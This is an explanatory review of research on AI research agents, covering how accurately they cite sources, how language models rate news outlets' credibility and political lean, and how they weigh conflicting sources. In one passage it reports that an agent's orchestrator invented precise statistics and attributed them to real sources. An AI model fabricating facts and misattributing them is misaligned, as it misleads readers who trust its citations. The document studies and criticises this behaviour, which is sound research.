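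| Onweller and colleagues | May 2026 | Claims that the cited page supports | Claude Opus 4.5 77%, Claude Haiku 4.5 69%, GPT-5.2 59%, Claude Opus 4.6 54%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49%, GPT-5.4 48%, GPT-5 Mini 39% |

The lower scores in the later audits don't show that agents got worse, because the audits used different questions, divided reports into claims differently and relied on different models as graders. *DRACO*'s overall score for its best system ranged from 50% to 76% depending on the grader. Perplexity produced both *DRACO* and that system, which is a reason for caution, although it based the tasks on requests where its users had been unhappy with the answer.

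Comparisons within one audit are safer. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant for every model in the table, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would have noticed few problems. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, so newer models weren't reliably better. Task completion rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only about 30 questions. Small gaps between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 77% and 39% is too large to dismiss.

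Narayanan Venkit and colleagues reported in August 2025 that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's research reports had no support from any listed source, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5. The Perplexity figure looks doubtful. By the paper's averages, a Perplexity report had about seven relevant statements and about six citations, of which three or four were accurate. If 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, nearly all the accurate citations must have been attached to statements that the grader considered irrelevant. That is possible, but a grading error seems at least as likely. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in the text.

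An accuracy rate also doesn't show how much a report contains. In Du and colleagues' tests, Gemini's reports averaged 111 supported citations and Perplexity's averaged 31. At the accuracy rates in the table, Gemini's reports would also have had about 25 unsupported citations each, and Perplexity's about three. Someone exploring a new subject might prefer Gemini's longer report, but a higher accuracy rate should matter more for an encyclopedia, because many of its readers look up only one fact.

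When AI research assistants search more, the pages they cite seem to support a smaller share of their claims. Onweller and colleagues limited how many times an agent could use tools, such as searching or opening a page. With a limit of two, cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, those figures fell to 17% and 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers think that models with more material mix up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but an agent that has searched only twice may also make fewer and simpler claims. The test compares each claim only with the page it cites, so it doesn't show that longer research makes reports less accurate. It does suggest that an AI author should record the source of each fact when it reads the page, instead of trying to match facts to sources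 at the end.

### Where in an agent do citations go wrong?

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, three open-source systems that divide the work among several agents. In each, a searcher extracts or summarises material from web pages, a researcher turns it into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

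The researchers checked each agent's sentences against the material that agent had received. This separates an agent that invents something from one that accurately repeats another's invention. They counted four kinds of mistake: stating something the material doesn't support, using material that had no citation, dropping the citation, and citing only some of the sources a sentence needs. The automatic method matched people's classifications on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

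The table shows how many of the sampled sentences or extracts contained a mistake, across 20 research tasks.

| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's output | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

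The agents were most accurate when they worked on one document at a time. AI-Q's searcher made many more mistakes than the other two because, unlike them, it summarised all the results of a search together. Combining sources therefore seems to be the main difficulty. The choice of model matters too. TrajectoryKit, which used a small model at every stage, did much worse than MS-Agent on similar single-page summaries.

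Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in the final reports back to their origin and attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's to the orchestrator. These shares probably overstate the orchestrator's role, because the method works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If the researcher agent invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method would attribute the error only to the orchestrator.

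The systems also made different types of errors. About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors, and 99% of the MS-Agent orchestrator's, were missing or incomplete citations for material the orchestrator had been given. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't see. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in final reports were unsupported statements, often precise statistics that the orchestrator had made up and attributed to a real source. Missing citations are easier to fix than unsupported statements, because a supporting page may already be in the system's records.

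Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. They replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts, and separately told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of sentences with adequate support from about 65% to about 70%, with no loss in the overall quality of the reports. The gains are similar to the margin of error, so a larger test is needed to confirm them. Passing on the original extracts is still a sensible default for an AI author, because it also preserves details about the source.

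### What a good citation score can hide

A report that cites only anonymous forum posts can still score 100% for citation support. Ben Avraham and colleagues use the term "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a report is true and up to date because its citations are accurate.

Scores for the overall quality of a report can miss this too. Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 subjects that change quickly, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States, and produced reports using either what was known in December 2025 or only what was known in January 2025. On *DeepResearch Bench*'s measure of comprehensiveness, the current reports scored 50.02 and the outdated ones 50.04.

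Testing only whether cited sources support a system's claims can miss differences in how well it chooses sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) measured the two separately. Chaganti turned 63 recent papers into research questions and asked a small language model to write a cited answer to each. In one version the model received the original paper's references, and in the other it used its own search results. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each source, the cited source supported 58% of its claims in both versions. But the model cited 60% of the original paper's references when it received them directly, and only about 40% when it used its own search.

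When the model used its own search, showing it more of each source raised support from 45% to 58%, but the model didn't cite more of the papers on the authors' reference lists. Those lists are an imperfect standard, since other papers might have served just as well, and a larger model would probably get different scores. The experiment still shows that an AI author can get better at representing its sources without getting better at choosing them.

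In larger models, too, being better at choosing sources may not mean being better at representing them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on *DRACO*'s criteria for citations (56% against 42%), but lower on Onweller and colleagues' test of support (54% against 77%). The tasks and tools differed, so this is only weak evidence. Perhaps Opus 4.6 was better at finding the documents that experts wanted, but worse at reporting what those documents contained.

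Ben Avraham and colleagues propose two additional checks. The first scores the reputation of each cited website, which has the same weakness as any single grade for a whole site. The second ignores the report's citations and searches for independent evidence on each claim. The second check could catch the wrong opening date in the Marrick Point history, but only if the evaluator finds the harbour board's logbook and gives it more weight than the book.

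## Do language models rate sources as human experts do?

An AI author that weighs sources by reputation needs ratings for far more sites than professional raters have covered, and the cheapest way to get them is to ask a language model. Models usually agree with professional raters about which news outlets are unreliable, but they agree less about the rest. Most of the models tested also rate right-leaning outlets lower than the experts do. Much of the agreement may come from models remembering outlets' reputations, which wouldn't help them rate outlets they have never encountered.

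Most of the studies compare models' ratings with those of two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). NewsGuard scores sites on nine criteria, including whether they correct errors and separate news from opinion. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, a site scoring below 60 out of 100 counts as unreliable. MBFC grades outlets on factual reporting, credibility and political bias.

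### Reliable or unreliable?

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked them to label each site reliable or unreliable, without defining either word. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates as unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rates as reliable. GPT-4o mini labeled 32% of those sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick labeled 35% unreliable.

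The first result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that called every site unreliable would score 100% on that measure. Rejecting a third of the good outlets is also a serious fault in an AI author, since a rejected local newspaper may be the only source that covered an event.

On the 916 sites that MBFC had also rated, the models were often more than 90% accurate for outlets with low or high credibility. For medium-credibility outlets, the verdict depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of these unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them more evenly. These verdicts aren't exactly errors, because the models could only choose "reliable" or "unreliable", and neither is the correct label for a medium outlet.

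### Ratings from the name alone

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only the web addresses of news sites and asked them to score each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if they didn't know the site. The 2025 version covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. It compares the models' scores with a combined expert rating using rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

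The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings and 0.79 with each other's. Yang and Menczer suggest the models give similar ratings because they learned from much of the same text. If so, an AI author gains little by asking three models about a source and counting their answers as three independent opinions.

Larger models more often answered that they didn't know a site, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models confused aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, with aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Answering "I don't know" is better than making a mistake, because the system can then read the site.

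Models did much better in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026), which tested three open models on 27 American and 20 German outlets. Their ratings of factual reporting correlated with MBFC's at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. All the outlets were prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys, which may have made them easier to rate. Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and how accurately models rated it, but the top tenth of their list held about 750 sites, most of them presumably less famous than these 47.

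### Political lean

Among the outlets NewsGuard rates as reliable, the models in Loru and colleagues' study called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers suspect the models learned to associate right-wing language with misinformation because the two often appear together in training text. When the models listed the words that led them to call a homepage unreliable, they often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state".

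Another possibility is that the right-leaning outlets NewsGuard accepts tend to score closer to its cut-off, where mistakes are easier to make. Loru and colleagues drew equal-sized samples from each political group, but the groups' scores could still differ.

For each of 2,683 outlets, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' score from the model's, then compared outlets with left-leaning and right-leaning audiences. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models favoured the left-leaning outlets. Because this method measures how far the models depart from the experts, the result can't be explained by models following the experts. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that this may be the only reason models seem left-leaning, since the experts' ratings are closer to those of people on the left.

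The researchers also told each model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. All nine models favoured right-leaning outlets as Republicans, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones as Democrats. Ratings given as an Independent were closer to the experts' than ratings given with no identity, and the average across all three identities was about as close. A single sentence in an AI author's instructions could therefore change which newspapers it rates as reliable, perhaps without the person who wrote the instructions intending it.

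### The same article under another masthead

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made pictures of news pages carrying six neutral articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a telescope, and put the name of one of eight outlets at the top. They asked the models, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no".

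Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, favoured "yes" by about 550 to 1 when the page showed the name of *The New York Times*, and "no" by about 100 to 1 when it showed that of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. Showing the logo instead of the name produced a similar ranking.

Liao and Cao describe the layout as fixed, but their setup gives the four highly rated outlets a broadsheet design and the other four a tabloid one. The design could therefore explain some of the gap between the two groups, but it can't explain the large differences within a group. On the same tabloid page, the model favoured "yes" by more than 4 to 1 for the *Daily Mail*.

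The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's. With only eight outlets, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 (weak) to 1.00 (perfect). A high correlation was also easier to get because four of the outlets were among the most respected in the world and the other four were tabloids. Even so, the model placed the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of MBFC's order.

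The researchers also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one that named its sources and cited public records and one that used anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. The name also mattered more than the sourcing in four of the six other models they tested.

Liao and Cao treat this as a failure because the model could identify the better-sourced version when asked directly. But their main question was about the source, and a sensible reader answering it would also give an outlet's record more weight than one article. The result would be more worrying if they had asked whether the article was accurate. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%.

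### Remembering a verdict or reaching one

A model could match the experts by assessing an outlet's work, or by recalling what people have written about it, including the experts' own ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of the organisations whose ratings the study used. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B named MBFC or AllSides, which rates political bias, in 1.8% of its explanations. Its training data evidently included text about these organisations, but this doesn't show that it recalled their rating of any particular outlet. The other two models rarely or never named them, but may have learned the ratings without mentioning where they came from.

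Loru and colleagues compared results with and without the homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 accuracy score of 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the page. GPT-4o mini barely improved, from 0.77 to 0.79. The page seems to have helped Gemini, but both models could do most of the task without it.

Models also retain information about how prominent a site is. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) compared five open models' ratings of the authority of web domains with PageRank, Google's link-based measure. The best correlation, 0.75, came when models saw only the domain names, and adding text from the page usually lowered the correlation. Google's researchers found PageRank almost unrelated to their trust scores, so the lower correlation could mean that reading the page helps a model judge reliability.

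It is still useful for a model to remember sound ratings of famous outlets. But a system that relies on published ratings would do better to look them up, since they come with dates and reasons. A remembered rating may also be older than a change such as CNET's sale to a new owner.

A good test of whether a model can assess outlets would use ones that started after its training ended and that nobody had yet rated. Experts would rate them without seeing the model's answers. The model would rate each outlet from its name alone, then from its articles with the name removed, and then from the same articles under another outlet's name. If the model can assess outlets, its ratings should be poor with the name alone, close to the experts' with the unnamed articles, and little changed when the name is false.

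Nobody seems to have run this whole test, or to have repeated Loru's or Yang and Menczer's full study with a leading model from 2026. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) comes closest. It describes a system that never receives the outlet's name. The system uses Llama 3.3 to check each article's facts against Google results and to look for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. It then adds up the results, giving full weight to articles from the outlet's latest year, half to those from the year before, and a third to those from the year before that. A simple classifier, trained on outlets that MBFC has rated, uses the totals to rate the outlet's credibility as low, medium or high.

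The researchers tested it on 60 outlets whose articles all appeared after Llama 3.3's release. Half were new outlets, and Llama 3.3 couldn't identify any of the 60 from the text. The system agreed with MBFC on 92% of them. GPT-5.5, asked to rate the same outlets from its existing knowledge, agreed on about 56%, compared with 33% for guessing.

This is good evidence that a system can judge an outlet from its articles alone, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 can't. The classifier had learned the boundaries between MBFC's ratings from about 240 other outlets, whereas GPT-5.5 had to guess them. The outlets were also new to Llama 3.3, but some may not have been new to GPT-5.5.

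In a separate test on all 300 outlets, GPT-5.5 read up to five articles from each and agreed with MBFC on only 59%. The other system may have done better because of its fact-checking, its training on MBFC's ratings or the larger number of articles it read, and the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes. The number of articles does matter. When the researchers examined a sample of the system's mistakes, none involved an outlet with eight or more articles. The system had rated Fox News highly based on one accurate article, for example, while MBFC gives the outlet low credibility.

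There is little evidence from other languages. Loru and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash read the homepages and selected articles of 27 Italian outlets. It identified all the outlets that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but it also rejected many that NewsGuard rated reliable. Fifty non-experts followed the same steps, and their verdicts had little or no relation to NewsGuard's. A model can therefore do better than ordinary readers and still fall well short of experts.

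### Do the experts agree with each other?

We shouldn't expect a model to agree with experts much more than experts agree with each other. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. The lowest correlations probably come from an index that lists only unreliable sites, because the researchers had to count every unlisted site as reliable. The correlation between NewsGuard and MBFC was 0.81, so the models Yang and Menczer tested, whose average correlation with experts was 0.50, had plenty of room to improve.

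The table shows some of the ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. NewsGuard allowed the researchers to publish only a few of its scores.

| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Panel of fact-checkers | Academic researchers' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
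| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Common Dreams | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The raters broadly agree on the order of the first four outlets, but not on Common Dreams, a left-wing site that MBFC rates well and the fact-checkers rate near zero. Cut-offs make small differences look large. Fox News was three points short of NewsGuard's pass mark, so a test like Loru and colleagues' would simply have marked a model wrong for calling it reliable.

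Part of the public doesn't accept the experts' verdicts. For the 27 American outlets in Wenzel Neves and colleagues' study, MBFC's ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with Democrats' trust in the outlets and 0.77 with Independents'. The correlation with Republicans' trust was −0.47, which wasn't statistically significant with so few outlets. Public trust doesn't measure accuracy, though. Comparing the ratings with the outlets' error rates, as suggested earlier for Wikipedia's list, would test both the models and the professional raters.

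People seem to agree more about types of source than about individual outlets. For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), experts judged how well six types of source, such as official, research and forum pages, suit ten subject areas. Their agreement was above 0.90 out of 1 in nine areas, but that statistic describes the average of several experts, so any two of them would agree less. Still, judgments of this kind cover the journals and official records that an encyclopedia depends on, whereas nearly all tests of models' ratings have used news sites.

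## What sways a language model when sources conflict?

A language model can rate a source highly when asked about it and still adopt another source's claim when the two disagree. Researchers test this by changing the names attached to conflicting claims and recording which claim a model picks. The models tested so far favour official bodies and newspapers over individuals. In one study, however, all 13 models chose an anonymous account's claim over a government registry's once the account's claim appeared twice.

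Preferring one source over another can be reasonable. If a registry and another source give different birth dates for the same person, and there is no other evidence, a reader should favour the registry's date. The preference becomes a fault when a model gives a source more or less weight than its accuracy deserves. None of the experiments in this section measured that directly.

Earlier work concentrated on the text. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) examined how a passage's relevance and style affect whether a model accepts it, but not how much the publisher matters.

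### Invented facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) built conflicts that only the source could help to settle. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other things from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, both tables describe a small-business owner called Sarah Kim, but one gives her birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Kim doesn't exist, so a model can't recall her birth date from its training, and neither date is more plausible than the other.

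The sources were fictional too, so no real outlet's reputation or politics could affect the results. They included the civil registry of a town called Silverbine Heights, newspapers with made-up place names, private individuals, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

The researchers first asked each question without naming any sources and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. They then added the sources and asked again:

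preference for A's source = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

Suppose a model gives 1986 a probability of 55% when no sources are named, perhaps because it tends to pick the first option. When the registry's name appears above the 1986 table and an account's name above the other, the probability rises to 75%. The difference of 20 percentage points is the model's preference for the registry over the account. Subtracting removes the effect of any tendency to pick an answer for reasons unrelated to the source. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

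The researchers tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, all older than today's leading models. Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Overall, the models ranked governments first, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media accounts last. This order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompt.

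For most models, the order also stayed the same when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". That was the best answer when the models had no sources, but seven of the 13 gave it a probability below 3%. Wikipedia's editors would list both birth dates, and an AI author needs to be able to do the same.

All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, so the models weren't just favouring bigger numbers. Favouring popular sources is harder to defend than favouring official records, since Google's trust scores for websites were almost unrelated to link popularity. A person's age, gender or academic title made only a small difference.

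### Repetition beats a better source

Schuster and colleagues then tested three kinds of conflict between a government agency and social media accounts. The table shows how far each moved the average preference from its level when the agency conflicted with one account whose own table appeared once.

| What the model saw on the accounts' side | Sources | Copies of the table | Change in preference |
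|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

Printing a table twice doesn't change the number of sources behind it, so a second source that agrees with the first should influence a model more than a second copy of the same text. The models did nearly the opposite. By subtraction, a second source changed their preference by about 4 to 6 points, while a second copy changed it by about 28 to 30.

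In most cases, the models also favored a repeated table with no source over a single table with a named source. People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect. They rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it even once before.

Several of an AI author's sub-agents may each read the same press release and include it in their notes. A model that reads the notes together could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

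The simplest remedy is to instruct the model. The researchers told the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility, and ignore mere repetition. This weakened the repetition bias, but only the largest Llama model returned to the preferences it had shown without repetition.

Extra training worked much better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and left one unchanged as a teacher. They trained the other to match the teacher's original answers even when one of the tables appeared twice. Training minimised this quantity:

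loss = 0.2 × (difference from the teacher when nothing repeats) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher's no-repetition answer when a table repeats)

The "difference" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The 0.2 term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the 0.8 term trains it to ignore the extra copy.

The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, and the tests used only governments and social media accounts. The researchers also added an instruction to assess credibility. When a government agency's table conflicted with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5. When the conflicting source was a social media account, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for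 the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

These are large improvements, but the researchers trained only one small model. The repeated tables were also identical, so a simple program could have deleted the duplicates. Copies on the web are often reworded or mixed with new material, and nobody has shown that the training works on those copies.

The training may also go too far. Afterwards, the model treated two accounts with separate tables more like two accounts named above a single table, a format in which the original models had given the second account very little credit. If the accounts are independent, their agreement is evidence under the earlier formula for combining sources. An AI author needs to discount copies while still counting independent confirmation, so it would be safer to record where each claim came from and merge the copies before the model weighs the evidence.

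### The same text under real names

With real sources, a model can also draw on what it has learned about their reputations. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and several small open ones. They gave each model pairs of news stories, research abstracts or product descriptions, with each text in a pair labelled as coming from a different news outlet, academic journal or conference, or online shop. The paired product descriptions were identical, while the paired stories and abstracts had the same meaning but different wording.

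The models had to choose the story that better met journalistic standards, the paper more suitable for a university reading list, or the better product to buy. The researchers controlled for the order of the texts and compared every source with every other. A model that judged only the text would have chosen each source about half the time, but several models strongly favoured some names. Larger models usually had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with each other.

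Many of these preferences varied sensibly by subject. Models chose papers labelled *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Other results were odd. For papers in computational linguistics, for example, models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

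The form of a source's name also affected the model's choice. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the organisation's name, but only 53% of the time when given the account name @apfactcheck. A system could avoid this inconsistency by identifying the organisation behind each account before passing the text to the model.

Khan and colleagues then used real news coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. They asked the models to pick the best of three articles, first with the outlets' names hidden and then with the names shown. Showing the names shifted most of the larger models' choices towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices largely followed the names, so a right-leaning article was picked more often under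 a left-leaning outlet's name.

Relying on the outlet's name is harder to justify here than it was for Sarah Kim's birthday, because the models could read the articles and the researchers had asked for one that was well written, informative and unbiased. An outlet's record is still relevant to whether its facts are right, but changing the name on an article doesn't make it better written.

Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Yet in Liao and Cao's experiment, described in the previous section, one sentence telling a model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet removed most of the effect of the outlet's name. The models and tasks differed, but the second instruction may have worked better because it told the model what to use as well as what to ignore.

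Another of Khan and colleagues' tests fits that explanation. They asked models to choose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. It chose the fastest seller 53.9% of the time without guidance and 69.3% when told to prioritise fast delivery. An AI author's instructions should therefore probably name the evidence that counts, such as whether a source's writer saw the event or links to the original record, instead of just asking the model to be unbiased.

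### Stated and actual preferences

Asking a model which source is more credible does not reliably predict which one it will favour when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their actual choices in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. In 139 of them, the stated preference pointed the same way as the actual one but was significantly stronger. In 38, the model significantly favoured one type when asked and the other when resolving a conflict. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B named older people as more credible but favoured younger people's claims in conflicts.

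Khan and colleagues also found that agreement between stated and actual preferences varied widely by model and type of source. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini ranked news accounts higher if they had fewer followers, but it tended to choose stories from accounts with more followers. Some models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since.

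This limits what we can learn from the rating studies in the previous section. A model might give an outlet the same rating as the experts but not use that rating when it writes. Developers therefore need to test the model on the writing task itself, with the same prompts and search results it will be given in use.

### Choosing from live search results

In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues ran a test closer to an AI author's work. They gave 12 agents 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. The agents ran their own web searches and chose which results to show the user. They saw only each result's title, web address and a short excerpt, and couldn't open the pages. Most of the models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were newer than those in the other two studies.

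A site's results may be chosen more often just because they are better or appear higher up. To allow for this, the researchers split each request into requirements, such as a paper's topic and method. Another language model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which requirements each result met. The researchers compared results that met exactly the same requirements but came from different sites, and reran each list so that every result appeared in every position.

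They then used a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that rates competitors from their head-to-head results, to give each site a preference score. A score of +10 means that the agent is expected to choose the site's results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average site. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 12 agents for some sites that are common in academic searches.

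| Site | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (papers on language technology) | +16 | +47 |
| arXiv (preprints) | +16 | +34 |
| Springer | +6 | +25 |
| US National Institutes of Health | +2 | +21 |
| ResearchGate | −11 | +19 |
| Emergent Mind (AI research site) | −22 | +13 |
| Medium (blogs) | −26 | −5 |
| Reddit | −38 | −21 |

Most of these preferences look reasonable for someone who wants academic papers. They are also consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-5.1 took 18% of its citations from Reddit. That finding was about a different model, and an agent can avoid Reddit when it has equally suitable alternatives but still cite it often if its search tool returns many Reddit pages.

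The agents sometimes chose a result from a preferred site even when it was less suitable. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met all the requirements that the other met and one more, and counted the cases where the agent chose only one of the two. When the less suitable result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the agent tended to avoid, the agent chose the less suitable one 68% of the time. This fell to 2% when the sites were reversed, and was 19% when the agent had no clear preference for either site. These figures are medians across the agents and the three kinds of request.

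Not all of the 68% are necessarily mistakes. The study calls a source "suitable" if its title and an excerpt match the request, whether or not the source is accurate. If a Medium post covered all three topics in a request and a paper from the ACL Anthology covered two, the study would class the post as the better result, but an encyclopedia might be right to cite the paper.

The sites' names may not explain the whole difference either. The researchers identified each agent's preferred sites from the same search runs, so a site's clearer excerpts could explain both why it counted as "preferred" and why it won these comparisons.

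Two further experiments isolated the effect of the name. Hiding the names and web addresses weakened the preferences in all 11 models tested. Restoring the names and addresses raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. Most of the change came from the web address alone.

The researchers also took pairs of equally suitable results and swapped their addresses without changing the text. Models chose the same text more often when it appeared under a preferred site's address, by 19 to 65 points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for academic papers. The site's name therefore matters in its own right. The academic figures are the best guide for an AI author, and they are much lower than the largest product figures.

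### How a preference can arise

Song and colleagues tested two possible causes. One is that a model learns during training that a certain source usually has the better answer, and then uses the source's name as a shortcut. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from made-up retailers. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a better and a worse response and trains it towards the better one. Which response was better depended only on the products, not the retailer.

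When one retailer had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose its product over an equally suitable one 70% to 75% of the time. When it had the better product in 20% of the pairs, they chose its product 25% to 29% of the time. When the retailers were equally good in training, the models showed almost no preference.

The same method weakened the models' existing preference for Amazon. Before training, they chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time.

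A model that writes an encyclopedia shouldn't be trained to treat all sources equally, because some are more accurate than others. In the experiment, the models' preferences roughly followed how often each retailer had been better, so training on claims with known answers might teach a model to favour sources roughly in line with their accuracy. None of these studies tried this, and a model trained this way might still rely on a source's name when the page itself contains better evidence.

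The other possible cause is missing information. In one example, a user wanted a children's clothing item for under $50, and neither excerpt gave a price. The agent chose Walmart's item because it expected Walmart to be cheap. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products in pairs like this, the agents chose the preferred retailer less often, by 3 to 28 points depending on the model.

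Telling the agent that the web address had no relation to the price had almost no effect on its preference. Telling it that the other retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false. An AI author can do better by opening the page and looking for what the excerpt left out. If the page doesn't contain it either, the author can search for another source or leave the claim out.

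### Are people less easily swayed?

In one experiment, source labels affected people more than models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models to rate how logical news comments were, from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. All the groups saw comments from the same collection, but the researchers told different groups that the comments came from a human, an AI, or one with help from the other, and gave one group no label.

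People rated fallacious comments 3.35 on average when they believed a human had written them, and 3.37 when they believed a human had used AI assistance. The average was 2.40 in the group that saw no label, and 2.53 and 2.59 in the other two groups. The labels made little difference to people's ratings of sound comments. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave similar ratings whatever the label, although Claude was much stricter than the other two about sound comments.

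This doesn't mean that models are less biased than people about sources in general, because the labels described who wrote the comments, not outlets with a record of accuracy. A model can also spot a fallacy in the text without knowing who wrote it, whereas the source was the only clue to Sarah Kim's birth date in her tables. Models may rely on names mostly when the text can't settle the question, which would also explain why adding a missing price weakened the shopping agents' preferences.

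### How much should a source count?

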